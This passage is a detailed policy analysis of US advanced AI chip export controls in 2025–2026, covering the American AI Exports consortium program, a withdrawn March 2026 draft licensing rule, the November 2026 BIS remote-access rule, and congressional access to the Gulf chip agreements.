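Foreign companies can be members, but the department normally expects American content to make up most of the hardware and an American company to own the models. In exceptional cases, it can let a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" be the main hardware supplier or provide the models, but only in a package for that company's home country. Humain, for example, could in principle be the national champion in a package for Saudi Arabia, but not in one for Egypt.

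If American content makes up at least 51% of the value of the hardware layer, the department presumes that the package meets the content part of its test. News reports often describe this presumption as a threshold. The notice is somewhat inconsistent about packages that fall short. One passage requires 51% unless the department makes an exception for a national champion, while a later one states that failing to reach 51% does not automatically disqualify a proposal.

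The calculation covers all the hardware together, which makes 51% easier to reach. Suppose a package includes $140 million of servers with 35% American content, and $60 million of cooling, storage and networking equipment with 90% American content. The American share would be $49 million plus $54 million, or 51.5% of the total, even though most of the money would go on mainly foreign-made servers. The department counts value from manufacturing in the United States, including American inputs, assembly and related services. It is less clear how much of the price of a chip designed by Nvidia in California and made in Taiwan would count.

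The ownership test is stricter for models. The company that owns a model must be at least 51% American-owned and free of control by a "country of concern", a category that includes China under a 2026 defense law. The department relaxes the test for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A consortium could use a French open-weight model if a qualifying American company deployed, secured and supported it, but could not use a Chinese one.

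### The security requirements

Consortium members, subcontractors and local partners cannot be based in a country of concern or be majority-owned from one. For other hardware suppliers, the department requires only that the consortium disclose any that come from such a country, so a package could apparently still contain power equipment from a Chinese manufacturer.

Applicants do not have to name most of their subcontractors and local partners. This could be a significant gap, because a local partner may install the servers and control access to the building, and officials would be relying on the anchor's word that the partner has no Chinese owner.

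The anchor must also describe how the package will protect software, AI systems and private data, and which American or comparable cybersecurity standards it will follow. The notice gives SP 800-53B as an example. This publication sorts the security controls that G42 uses in Abu Dhabi into sets for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, but the department does not specify which set a package should meet.

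These requirements mostly concern software and ownership, and would do little to stop someone from physically removing servers. The notice does not require a consortium to keep an inventory of chips, check their location, screen customers who rent them or admit American inspectors. BIS's January 2026 policy on selling H200s to China is much more specific about testing and remote users. China is a riskier destination, but the program's packages can include far more powerful chips than the H200.

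The White House had envisaged something stronger. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Commerce Department use the program to promote deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards", according to *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration. The institute suggests that the commerce secretary could require location verification on high-end chips sold through the program, but the April notice did not require it.

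### How the department judges proposals

The commerce secretary decides whether a proposal is in the national interest, in consultation with the Departments of State, War (the renamed Defense Department) and Energy and the White House science office. The International Trade Administration lists four considerations: compliance with the program's rules, the goals of the executive order, national security, and cybersecurity. It does not use a fixed scoring formula, and the weight of each consideration can change with the proposal and the market.

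Officials generally favor markets with proven demand where American help could sway buyers against technology from a country of concern. But an applicant does not need a buyer, and letters from interested customers are optional.

The program does not limit the number of packages, so applicants do not compete for a fixed number of places. A rejected consortium can revise its proposal and try again. The department promises to notify unsuccessful applicants, but it does not promise to give reasons.

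### What designation brings

The department calls its approval "designation". A designated package joins a menu that American officials can show to foreign buyers. It can also receive one or more of these benefits, if officials decide that they are in the US interest:

- introductions to foreign officials and support in pursuing particular deals
- a place at program events
- priority when BIS reviews a related license application
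- priority referral to government agencies that provide finance

Designation does not guarantee a license, a loan, diplomatic support or a sale. The department can also help a competing consortium or a company outside the program.

Under the notice, designation does not guarantee approval of an export license, and every resulting transaction must comply with export regulations and license conditions. Priority may get an application reviewed sooner, but it does not change the standard BIS applies. Faster review could still be less careful if BIS is short of staff, though the notice does not authorize officials to skip any checks.

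The table shows when the chips in a designated package would need a license in December 2026. It assumes that the buyer has no Chinese parent and does not supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

| Buyer | License for the most capable chips | Value of priority review |
|---|---|---|
| Indian company in India | Not required | None |
| Saudi company in Saudi Arabia | Required | Possibly a faster decision |
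| Indonesian company in Indonesia | Required since November 19, 2026 | Possibly a faster decision |
| American company's data center in Indonesia | Not required if it meets reporting requirements | None |
| G42 in the UAE | Not required until April 6, 2027, if all end users are on the approved list | None before that date |

Priority review became more useful in November 2026. On November 16, the day the department named the consortia, BIS released its rule requiring licenses for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Until then, most exporters to those countries did not have to apply for a license, so priority review could not help them.

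The financial help may be modest. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Export-Import Bank launched an "ExportAI" initiative on May 21, 2026, to support designated exports. The bank had about $100 billion of unused lending capacity in September 2025, but its chair planned to use it for critical minerals, nuclear energy and natural gas, according to the America First Policy Institute. The International Development Finance Corporation, which invests in projects abroad, has a limit of $205 billion but has never committed more than $12 billion in a year. At $40,000 per GPU, $12 billion would not quite buy the chips for a one-gigawatt data center. The institute wants the two agencies to reserve up to a quarter of their capacity, or about $75 billion, for the program.

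Government money can attract private lenders, so it does not have to cover a whole project. But each agency still applies its own lending rules to projects referred to it and can reject weak ones.

### A package on its way to a buyer

Suppose an American cloud company in Texas forms a consortium with a server maker, a model developer and three smaller firms that handle data, security and hospital software. It applies in June 2026 to sell to Southeast Asia but does not have a customer yet.

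The cloud company proposes the first security terms. It could promise to count its chips every month and check everyone who rents them, or describe little more than passwords and encryption. The notice does not specify whether the consortium would have to keep such promises after designation.

Commerce officials can ask for more during their review. They have considerable influence then because the consortium wants their approval, and they could ask every applicant for the same chip security measures. But the notice does not provide for attaching conditions to a designation or for revoking it if the consortium later behaves badly. Officials would probably have to make their demands informally, by delaying approval or suggesting that the consortium revise its plan.

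Suppose the department designates the package, and American diplomats find an interested buyer, a state-owned hospital group in Jakarta that wants 4,000 GPUs. The State or Commerce Department could use talks over the sale to seek an assurance from the Indonesian government, such as a promise that customs officers will stop unlicensed shipments of servers to China. Indonesia could in turn insist, for instance, that patient records stay in the country.

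The exporter then applies to BIS for a license, because the hospital group is an Indonesian company. BIS may only now learn who will hold the chips, since the consortium did not have to name its customers in June. The license review is the strongest point of control in the process, because BIS can attach enforceable conditions to the license.

The companies could avoid that step if the cloud company built its own data center near Jakarta and rented computing power to the hospitals. The chips would then go to an American company, which would not need a license if it met BIS's reporting requirements. BIS could not then set conditions for this sale, although its general restrictions on serving Chinese companies would still apply.

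If the Export-Import Bank finances the purchase, it could also require security audits in the loan agreement and demand repayment if the hospital group refuses them. The consortium could write security duties into its sales contract and stop supporting the software if servers go missing. These loan and contract terms would matter more if the buyer were in India, where BIS would not normally have a license to attach conditions to. In such countries, the program could give the United States some of the bargaining power it otherwise lacks, but only over buyers who want its help or money.

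### The first 33 consortia

The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications. The Commerce Department designated 33 of them, or 42%, in its first group. The other 45 may have been unsuccessful, or some may still have been under review.

The decisions took longer than planned. The department had intended to check each application within 14 business days and decide on complete ones within another 60 days. On that schedule, even a consortium that applied on the last day could have expected an answer by about September 19. The department announced the designations about two months later, although it may have had to ask some applicants for more information.

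By then the administration had changed "AI" in the program's name to "SI", for "Super Intelligence". Nineteen companies lead the 33 consortia, and several lead more than one, according to India New England News' *Indian American-Led Tech Giants Among Companies Selected for U.S. AI Export Initiative* (2026). The leaders include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake.

Salesforce, a business software company, leads another consortium. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the package combines Salesforce's cloud system, data management by Informatica, and AI agents that run on models from Salesforce and other companies. If the servers stay in the United States, a foreign ministry could use this package without importing any chips. Salesforce could then gain a great deal from introductions to foreign ministers, though it would have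 no use for priority in chip licensing.

The department planned to open applications for on-demand consortia on November 30. At the beginning of December, it was too soon to judge the program by its sales because the November announcements concerned packages on offer, not completed deals. The U.S. Department of Commerce calls its November chip deal with Qatar, worth tens of billions of dollars, an "SI Partnership". Despite the similar name, no public information clearly links that deal to the 33 packages.

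### The main criticisms

Many of the objections concern how much the department has left open. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the department has left the main strategic decisions to industry while telling companies little about target markets, how it will evaluate proposals or what foreign partners want. They would ask whether a deal has a serious customer, whether the country might turn to either the United States or China, and whether the use would be costly to switch later. They would also make support conditional on customer checks, cybersecurity and measures against chip smuggling.

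In the notice, the department offers little justification for its discretion beyond stating that the right balance depends on the proposal and the market. That argument is reasonable, since a fixed score could easily favor a large sale to a rich ally over a small one in a country where Huawei is about to win the contract. Because the number of designations is not capped, a questionable designation also does not take a place from a better applicant.

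Officials still have to choose which of the 33 designated packages to show, for example, a foreign health minister, and the notice does not explain how. Favoritism could do the most damage at this step. Even a supportive opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, concedes that well-connected companies have too often captured American export promotion programs.

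Bundling has drawn criticism because many customers do not need all five layers. A bank with its own data center may want only a model and some software. In its comments to the department, CNAS recommended a modular approach and common technical standards that would let buyers upgrade without depending on one vendor. It also urged the department to take seriously other countries' fears of becoming dependent on American technology.

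The department has partly met these concerns. Buyers can take only some layers of a package, and on-demand consortia need not offer all five. A foreign country can also include its own companies as national champions. The Examiner article defends including data systems, arguing that many AI projects disappoint because organizations have not first put their data in order. That is a good reason to offer help with data, but it does not show that every customer should buy that help from the same group of companies.

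Large companies have some advantages. An anchor needs international experience and enough staff to manage work in several countries, and a company with products in most layers needs fewer partners. The leaders named so far are mostly very large, but this does not prove that the department favored large companies, because there is no full public comparison of successful and unsuccessful applicants. Smaller companies can also join as members, and on-demand consortia may suit them better.

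Winter-Levy and Tawil suggest that in a few strategically important cases, the government could write a detailed request based on a foreign partner's needs and invite American companies to respond. The partner would choose the winner. This would let small companies compete without already having useful contacts in, for example, Jakarta.

They also worry that the program will support deals that companies would have made anyway. Supporting deals that need government help would achieve more, but they point out that those deals are also the most likely to become expensive failures. The CNAS comments recommend concentrating scarce resources on "swing markets" where private companies might invest too little.

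The same problem limits what the program can do for chip security. A company with an easy sale to an Indian buyer does not need diplomatic help or a government loan. If the department attached demanding security terms to designation, that company could sell outside the program. The terms would mainly apply to companies that needed help, and their chips are not necessarily the most likely to end up in China.

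The America First Policy Institute proposes linking the program to a single licensing process for AI chips, with security requirements based on the amount of computing power and the risk of diversion in each country. This would give companies a much stronger reason to take part, but it would also turn a voluntary sales program into something close to a general licensing rule.

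## The attempts to write a replacement rule in 2026

When BIS stopped enforcing the January 2025 rule, it promised a replacement but gave no date. The Commerce Department drafted one in early 2026. The draft would have extended something like the Gulf bargain worldwide, granting chip licenses in return for government promises and, for the largest orders, possibly investment. The department withdrew it on March 13, about two weeks after other agencies began reviewing it. BIS did not issue general rules until November 2026, and those require licenses in far fewer countries.

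### The March 2026 draft by order size

The public first saw only the draft's title. On February 26, 2026, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews planned regulations, listed a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" as pending, Freifeld reported for Reuters. The department never published the text. The most detailed account is a March 5 story by Alper and Nellis, also of Reuters, which described a document they had seen.

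The requirements rose with the size of the order. The electricity figures below assume that one chip means one GPU and that each GPU needs 3.1 kilowatts, the figure for Humain's project in Saudi Arabia.

| Size of order | What the draft would have required | Electricity needed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | A license, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that prevented clustering | Up to 3 megawatts |
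| Up to 100,000 chips | Government assurances | Up to 310 megawatts |
| Up to 200,000 chips | Possibly visits by US export control officials as well | Up to 620 megawatts |
| 200,000 chips or more | Foreign investment in US data centers, or security guarantees | 620 megawatts or more |

The software condition for small orders was meant to stop buyers from linking their chips with others into a large cluster. Companies train the largest AI models on many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results over fast connections. A few hundred chips that cannot join a larger cluster can still run a bank's chatbot or a university's experiments, but they are of little use for training a leading model.

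The condition would also have made it harder to split up orders. Without it, a buyer could set up twenty companies, have each one order 900 chips, and connect the machines afterward. Its effectiveness would have depended largely on how hard the software was to remove. Exporters such as Nvidia and AMD, which have a commercial interest in keeping their customers happy, would have been responsible for the monitoring.

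Most large projects would have fallen into the next tier, where the buyer's government would have had to give assurances. That tier would have included the department's approvals for G42 and Humain, which covered 35,000 GB300s each. According to the document, the administration had already required Saudi Arabia to give assurances before it could buy advanced chips. That was new information, because the department's announcement of Humain's approval had mentioned only requirements on the company.

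Under the draft, a German company that wanted 5,000 chips would have needed assurances too, whereas the January 2025 rule would have required only a certification. The Trump administration had rejected that rule partly because it offended friendly governments, but its own draft would have been stricter for the closest allies.

The top tier is the hardest to interpret because the published descriptions of the document don't make clear whether its requirements were added to those of the lower tiers. It seems more likely that they were, so the largest buyers would have needed assurances and site visits as well as the investment or security guarantees they offered. Otherwise, a government that offered investment might have ordered 250,000 chips without making a security promise that a country ordering 50,000 had to make.

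They also leave the unit of measurement unclear. The January 2025 rule counted computing power, so a more powerful chip used up more of a country's allowance. If the March 2026 draft counted the number of chips, a buyer could have stayed under a threshold by ordering fewer, more powerful ones. The department may have intended to count in equivalents of a particular chip, as it had for G42 and Humain.

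### How the Reuters and Bloomberg accounts fit together

Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would have to seek US permission for "virtually all exports" of AI chips, a broader rule than Reuters' list of thresholds might suggest. Reuters reported a possible exemption for small orders.

The two accounts are compatible. The draft apparently started from a worldwide license requirement, and the thresholds determined what a buyer or its government had to do to satisfy it. "Virtually all" is consistent with an exemption below 1,000 chips, especially since small orders probably account for a modest share of chips sold. Reuters also noted that the proposal would not have affected blacklisted countries such as Russia, which already could not get the chips.

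Reuters wrote that officials were "debating" a framework, while Bloomberg reported that they had written draft regulations. Both were right, since the department had already sent a text to other agencies and officials still disagreed about it. Both outlets warned that the plan could change, and Bloomberg added that the administration might shelve it.

### The plan to formalize the Gulf approach

On March 5 the Commerce Department confirmed on X that it was debating new rules. It denied that they would resemble the January 2025 rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". It pointed instead to its agreements in the Middle East and wrote that there were "ongoing internal government discussions about formalizing that approach".

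A formal rule would have made part of the approach public. Governments and companies would have known in advance how many chips a buyer could order before its government had to give an assurance, and roughly when to expect American inspectors. In the Gulf, by contrast, the department had announced quantities only after negotiating them. Publishing the thresholds would not necessarily have made each government's promises public, however. Outsiders might have learned, for example, that Germany had given an assurance without being able to read it.

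Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Alper and Nellis that the proposal could help the government deal with diversion to China and make the build-out of the most powerful AI supercomputers more secure. But because the license requirements applied globally, he was concerned that the administration meant to use them as "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security".

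The investment condition strongly supports this objection. A German investment in an Ohio data center, however large, cannot reveal that servers are missing from a data center in Frankfurt, as a visit by an export control official can. Even so, the draft's security measures were more specific than anything BIS had published about G42 or Humain, and a license requirement for Malaysia or Singapore would have addressed a weakness in the existing rules. The administration could have had those benefits without requiring licenses for Germany or Japan.

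### The withdrawal on March 13

On Friday, March 13, the government updated its regulatory website to show that the review had ended and the department had withdrawn the draft rule. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the notice gave no other details.

A US official told Reuters that "this supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft", and that the discussions reported earlier had all been preliminary. That is a weak explanation for a withdrawal, since every regulation is a draft while agencies review it. A former official told Freifeld that the decision probably reflected differing views within the administration about how to achieve AI supremacy while protecting national security. This interpretation comes from one unnamed person, but it is more plausible, because a worldwide license requirement would have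 forced the administration to choose between selling American chips as widely as possible and keeping control of who bought them.

The withdrawal left the United States without a replacement ten months after BIS had promised one.

### How the November 2026 rule came about

Over the following months, BIS issued two narrower measures, guidance on Chinese-owned companies in May and a rule for the Emirates in July. Neither addressed Chinese companies that rented computing power from data centers they did not own.

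By November the department was under pressure to close that gap. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process and suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. One source of the pressure was Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company whose imports Malaysia was investigating. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) refers to reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and notes that some of the chips may have gone to China. At an assumed $40,000 each, $12 billion would buy about 300,000 GPUs, as many as the United States later authorized for Qatar through 2028. Chip exports to Singapore did not require a license when Megaspeed was buying.

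The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on November 16. According to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. BIS normally writes export controls itself. The statement suggests that the White House and the Treasury had taken over a job that the Commerce Department had failed to finish in March, although the press release does not explain the arrangement.

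The rule took effect on November 19, when the Federal Register published it at 91 FR 74970. It is an "interim final rule", which lets an agency put a regulation into force before taking comments. Johnson reports that BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip the usual notice and comment period. Companies had to follow most of the rule three days after they first saw the text.

### What BIS repealed and what it kept

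The repeal removed the worldwide license requirement, which BIS had declined to enforce for eighteen months, and the control on AI model weights. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, lists other repealed provisions, including the national allowances and the exceptions for small orders and for companies from the 18 allies and partners.

Gayed also reports that BIS removed the validated end user framework, which offered data centers advance approval. Operators in countries subject to license requirements now have one fewer way to learn in advance what BIS would accept.

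BIS kept some useful parts of the January 2025 rule. Morrison Foerster cites a license exception for manufacturing advanced chips and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. The new country controls depend on that worldwide reach, because it lets BIS control chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Brazil, for example.

The November 2026 rule also tightened the controls on chip factories. Manufacturers and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they show otherwise. BIS left fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer is in a country subject to license requirements. This makes it harder for a company to avoid the controls by designing its own AI chip and ordering it from a foreign factory.

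### Licenses for five more countries

Sellers now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS describes the diversion risk in these countries as "higher-than-normal" in one passage and "unacceptable" in another. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

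The requirement does not apply if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. Microsoft could send 50,000 chips to its own data center in Johor without a license, while a Malaysian competitor there would have to apply for one for each order. The seller has to report such exempt shipments to BIS, and Gayed says the first monthly reporting cycle starts on December 1, 2026.

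The exclusion has a reasonable security rationale. An American parent company has staff, money and a reputation within reach of US prosecutors, so it has more to lose from a violation than a small trading company in Jakarta. The reports would also give BIS some record of how many chips American companies install in the five countries. But American ownership does not stop a local employee from stealing servers or a customer from lying about who owns it. The exclusion also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage, as Gayed emphasizes, because only their foreign rivals face delays and possible refusals.

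The rule is harder on small local buyers than either earlier plan. A Malaysian university that wanted 200 H100s could have used the small-order exception in the January 2025 rule, or perhaps the exemption in the March 2026 draft. The sale now needs a license unless another exception applies. Two hundred chips are not a serious strategic concern, so requiring a license for such a small order may add paperwork without improving security much.

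The table compares the March 2026 draft, as Reuters and Bloomberg described it, with the rule BIS issued. It covers only buyers that have no Chinese parent and do not supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

| Buyer and order | March 2026 draft | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| German company, 5,000 chips in Germany | License, with German government assurances | No license |
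| Indian company, 50,000 chips in India | License, with Indian government assurances | No license |
| Malaysian university, 200 chips in Malaysia | Possible exemption, with monitoring and software against clustering | License |
| American company, 50,000 chips in Malaysia | License; unclear whether assurances would be needed | No license, but the seller must report |
| Saudi company, 250,000 chips in Saudi Arabia | License, with investment or security guarantees | License |

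### The control on data centers with Chinese customers

The other new license requirement applies worldwide. A seller needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that supplies significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, at one data center or across several linked ones. BIS will review applications case by case. The requirement also applies if a data center takes on such customers after its chips arrive. It does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. Operators that were already above the threshold must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS still holds that renting out computing power is not in itself an export, but,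 as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, it narrowed the exemption by controlling the chips that make the service possible.

### Government assurances under the new rule

The March 2026 draft gave government assurances a defined place in licensing, but BIS does not mention them in its summary of the November 2026 rule. Under case-by-case review, officials could still consider a foreign government's promises when they decide on a data center's license, and BIS can attach conditions to any license it grants. But the summary includes no easier treatment in return for an assurance, and no explanation of how one of the five countries could get off the list.

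The summary is more explicit about penalties. BIS may penalize countries that tolerate evasion, and it may also put individual foreign companies on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. The measures against companies are more precise than the tariffs behind Malaysia's 2025 trade agreement because they can target a single smuggler.

Under this approach, Malaysia and the other four governments can offer tougher customs checks to get licenses for local data centers, but the summary doesn't indicate how many chips that would get them. The March 2026 draft would at least have specified which orders required a government promise. The obvious course now is for each government to negotiate a separate deal, as the Gulf states did.

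### The effect on the Gulf agreements

The November 2026 rule left the Gulf agreements in place. It restored the older license requirement for Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which gave a clear legal basis to the system in which those agreements operate. Saudi and Qatari buyers still need licenses, while G42 and the other approved buyers in the Emirates keep the special treatment that BIS gave them in July.

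The Qatar deal is good evidence that the two systems were meant to coexist. The Commerce Department announced it on November 23, four days after the rule took effect, and agreed to authorize up to 300,000 chips. Under the March 2026 draft, a single order of that size would have been in the top tier. The department dropped its plan to write the Gulf approach into a general regulation but kept using the approach.

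The control on data centers probably applies to G42 as well as Humain, and its threshold of about 760 H100s is very low for operators of their size. The threshold is less than 1% of the 100,000 chips that Qatar's national company can buy, even if those chips are no more powerful than H100s.

### Reactions and pending changes

Singapore immediately began reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Malaysia, which already required permits for outgoing chips, asked American officials how the new licensing would work. Both governments had good reason to be careful, since their data center industries depend on American chips. Protesting too strongly could also make them look as though they wanted to protect the trade that BIS was trying to stop.

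In Washington, the rule pleased some of the strongest supporters of controls on China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called it "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" in the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Gayed praised it for nearly the opposite reason, calling it one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy.

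Moolenaar focused on the new controls and Gayed mainly on the repeal. The November 2026 rule mostly tightened the restrictions that companies faced in practice. A Thai company could buy 5,000 H100s without a license on November 18 but needed one on November 19. The new rule is lighter than the text of the January 2025 rule, but BIS had never enforced that text.

The law firm Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the 12 million TPP threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power across linked data centers. Both affect how much an operator has to change. A company with six linked sites may have to count all its Chinese customers together, and the law firm suggests that operators consider separating the equipment that serves those customers from the rest. A Chinese company might also use separation to get around the control by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected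 operators, staying under the threshold at every one, although it would have difficulty training a single large model that way.

The firm also says that some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of data centers that already served Chinese companies are "contestable." Operators had relied on BIS's earlier opinions about remote access, and they may face penalties for work they thought was allowed if the agency now maintains that some of it was illegal.

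Companies and governments can submit comments until January 19, 2027. BIS can revise the rule in response, but the rule remains in force in the meantime. The deadline for data center operators with existing Chinese customers is February 17, 29 days after comments close, so they will probably have to apply for licenses before they know whether BIS will change the threshold.

Congress could also change the rules itself. In early December 2026, chip provisions were pending in the annual defense authorization bill. If Congress passed them, BIS could not simply stop enforcing them and later repeal them by regulation, as it did with the January 2025 rule.

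## What Congress and the public can see of the terms

A member of Congress can learn much more about a chip deal than a journalist can, but often has to ask. The law requires the Commerce Department to keep licenses and their conditions confidential, but the State Department must report many agreements with foreign governments to Congress and then publish them. The table compares the two main Gulf deals with two agreements whose texts are public.

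| Layer | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia | United Kingdom | Malaysia | Access for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework text | Official summary | Joint statement | Published | Published | State must report binding texts and significant non-binding ones |
| Government commitments | Described in general terms | Barely described | Published; none on guarding chips | Published; includes a duty to align with US controls | As above, including side letters |
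| License | Withheld; buyer and maximum announced; G42 exempt since July 2026 | Withheld; buyer and maximum announced | Not needed by most buyers | Not needed by most buyers until November 2026; now confidential | On a committee's request |
| License conditions | Withheld; general subjects named | Withheld; general subjects named | None for most buyers | None for most buyers until November 2026; now confidential | On a committee's request |
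| Compliance reports | None made public | None made public | Text requires none on chips | Trade agreement requires none on chips | On a committee's request, if BIS holds them |

The public texts have little practical effect on chip security. The British text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, is available in full but doesn't require anyone to secure chips. Malaysia's agreement did contain a duty on export controls, but the governments never ratified it.

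Saudi Arabia's promises are the hardest to determine. The State Department's *Joint Statement* (2025) records that the two countries' foreign ministers signed the AI partnership and calls it a historic step. MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025) quotes the department's list of what the agreement includes. The list begins with the supply of advanced semiconductors and ends with investment, but doesn't mention protecting the semiconductors.

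### Why licenses are confidential

The Export Control Reform Act requires the Commerce Department to withhold license applications, licensing decisions and related information from the public unless the secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. A freedom-of-information request for G42's licenses would therefore almost certainly fail. A court upheld similar secrecy under an earlier export law.

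The secretary's discretion lets the U.S. Department of Commerce choose which facts to make public. In November 2025, for example, it disclosed the buyers and maximum quantities for the two Gulf approvals but not the security requirements.

Congress has better access, because a committee responsible for export controls can obtain license information if its chair or ranking member (the senior minority member) asks for it. The committee must keep confidential material secret unless it decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.

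Since August 2025, Congress has also required a regular report on some licenses. The U.S. Code's *Licensing* requires the report to name each applicant and end user, describe the item, estimate its value, and give the decision and the date, place and result of inspections abroad. These details would be very useful to have about G42 and Humain, but the report covers only organizations in Country Group D:5 that are also on one of two US blacklists, and the Emirates and Saudi Arabia were in D:4 when the report began.

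### The duty to report agreements

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 because presidents were making international agreements without its involvement and sometimes without its knowledge. The act originally covered only binding agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains that a 2022 amendment extended it to "qualifying non-binding instruments". A text qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or ranking member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee or the House Foreign Affairs Committee writes to the secretary of state about it.

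The U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions* sets the deadlines. If the Commerce Department concluded the Emirati framework on May 15, 2025, and it took effect that day, the department would have had 15 days to send the text to the State Department, which would have had to include it in its next monthly report to Congress. The text should have been public within 120 days, by about September 12. On the same assumptions, the deadline for publishing the Saudi partnership was in mid-March 2026.

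Under the act, the "text" of an agreement includes any side letters and implementing arrangements the governments made in conjunction with it. If the security commitments were in a separate letter, the State Department could not satisfy the law by filing only a four-paragraph summary.

Both Gulf frameworks probably fall under the act. If they are binding, it covers them automatically. If they are not, coverage depends on State Department criteria that include a text's importance to relations with another country and the level of congressional or public interest. Both frameworks seem to meet these two criteria strongly. But the agency that negotiated a text makes the first assessment of whether it is significant enough to report, according to the State Department rule on GovInfo. If Commerce negotiated the Emirati framework, its own officials would have made that assessment.

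The State Department's duty to publish also has exceptions for texts that contain classified information or information that another law exempts from disclosure. The Export Control Reform Act exempts license details, so the department could lawfully keep a framework that discussed G42's licenses off its website. It would still have to send the framework to Congress, with a classified annex if necessary.

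Some promises may not exist in writing. The act requires officials to write down the substance of oral agreements, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the act does not explicitly require this for non-binding ones. Officials might never have written down an informal understanding that the Emirates could import 500,000 chips a year, for example, leaving no document to report.

### Whether the State Department reported the Gulf texts

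Public evidence on this is incomplete. The State Department's January 2026 list of non-binding instruments contains 12 texts that the department reported to Congress on January 30. Ten concern health programs or the transfer of migrants, and none of the 12 is an AI agreement with a Gulf country.

The governments signed the Saudi partnership in November, so it belonged in the December report, and the January list isn't strong evidence that the department failed to report it. The Emirati framework should have appeared months earlier. The department could also have treated either text as a binding agreement, which it would report separately. Still, the January list includes a joint fact sheet with Australia, so the department evidently doesn't limit this reporting to formal documents.

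The department's general record makes a late or missing report plausible. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published its first audit of how the department had carried out the 2022 amendment. According to Lawfare, the department had reported 311 agreements and non-binding texts between October 2023 and March 2025. Lawfare concluded that the department had done "not terribly well" at following the law. The Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* notes that Congress sometimes learned of commitments months after officials had finalized them. The audit period ended before the Gulf deals, so these findings do not directly cover those deals.

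An agency risks little by missing a deadline, because under the Code of Federal Regulations a departure from the department's reporting rules does not affect an agreement's validity or give anyone grounds to sue.

Any of the four senior committee members can request the text, however. In April 2025 the ranking member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee requested the US arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States. The State Department included the diplomatic notes in its May report, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the Emirati framework is non-binding, a similar letter could force the department to give its text to Congress, though not necessarily the public. Committee leaders can also request later implementing arrangements, which the secretary has to provide within 30 days. These might include the rules for G42's Regulated Technology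 Environment, if the two governments agreed to those rules in writing.

### The rulemaking process and how BIS bypassed it

General rules are much easier for outsiders to examine. BIS has to publish the text, and normally explains its reasons and invites comments. The January 2025 rule included a long explanation of why BIS chose each threshold, so critics could challenge its reasoning. Even when BIS does not take comments in advance, as in November 2026, companies can still read the requirements.

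BIS suspended the January 2025 rule by press release in May 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked GAO about the suspension on November 19, 2025, the day the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 and Humain. GAO had to decide whether the announcement was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures for disapproving it.

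GAO's legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026) treats the order not to enforce the January 2025 rule separately from the plan to repeal it. GAO concluded that the order was itself a rule because it came from an agency, applied to every company the January 2025 rule covered, and set policy for the future.

GAO rejected the Commerce Department's argument that the announcement was not final and merely told the public how the department would use its enforcement discretion. GAO found that BIS had given its enforcement staff a definite instruction, and that the department could not point to a comment period or any other procedure that might change it.

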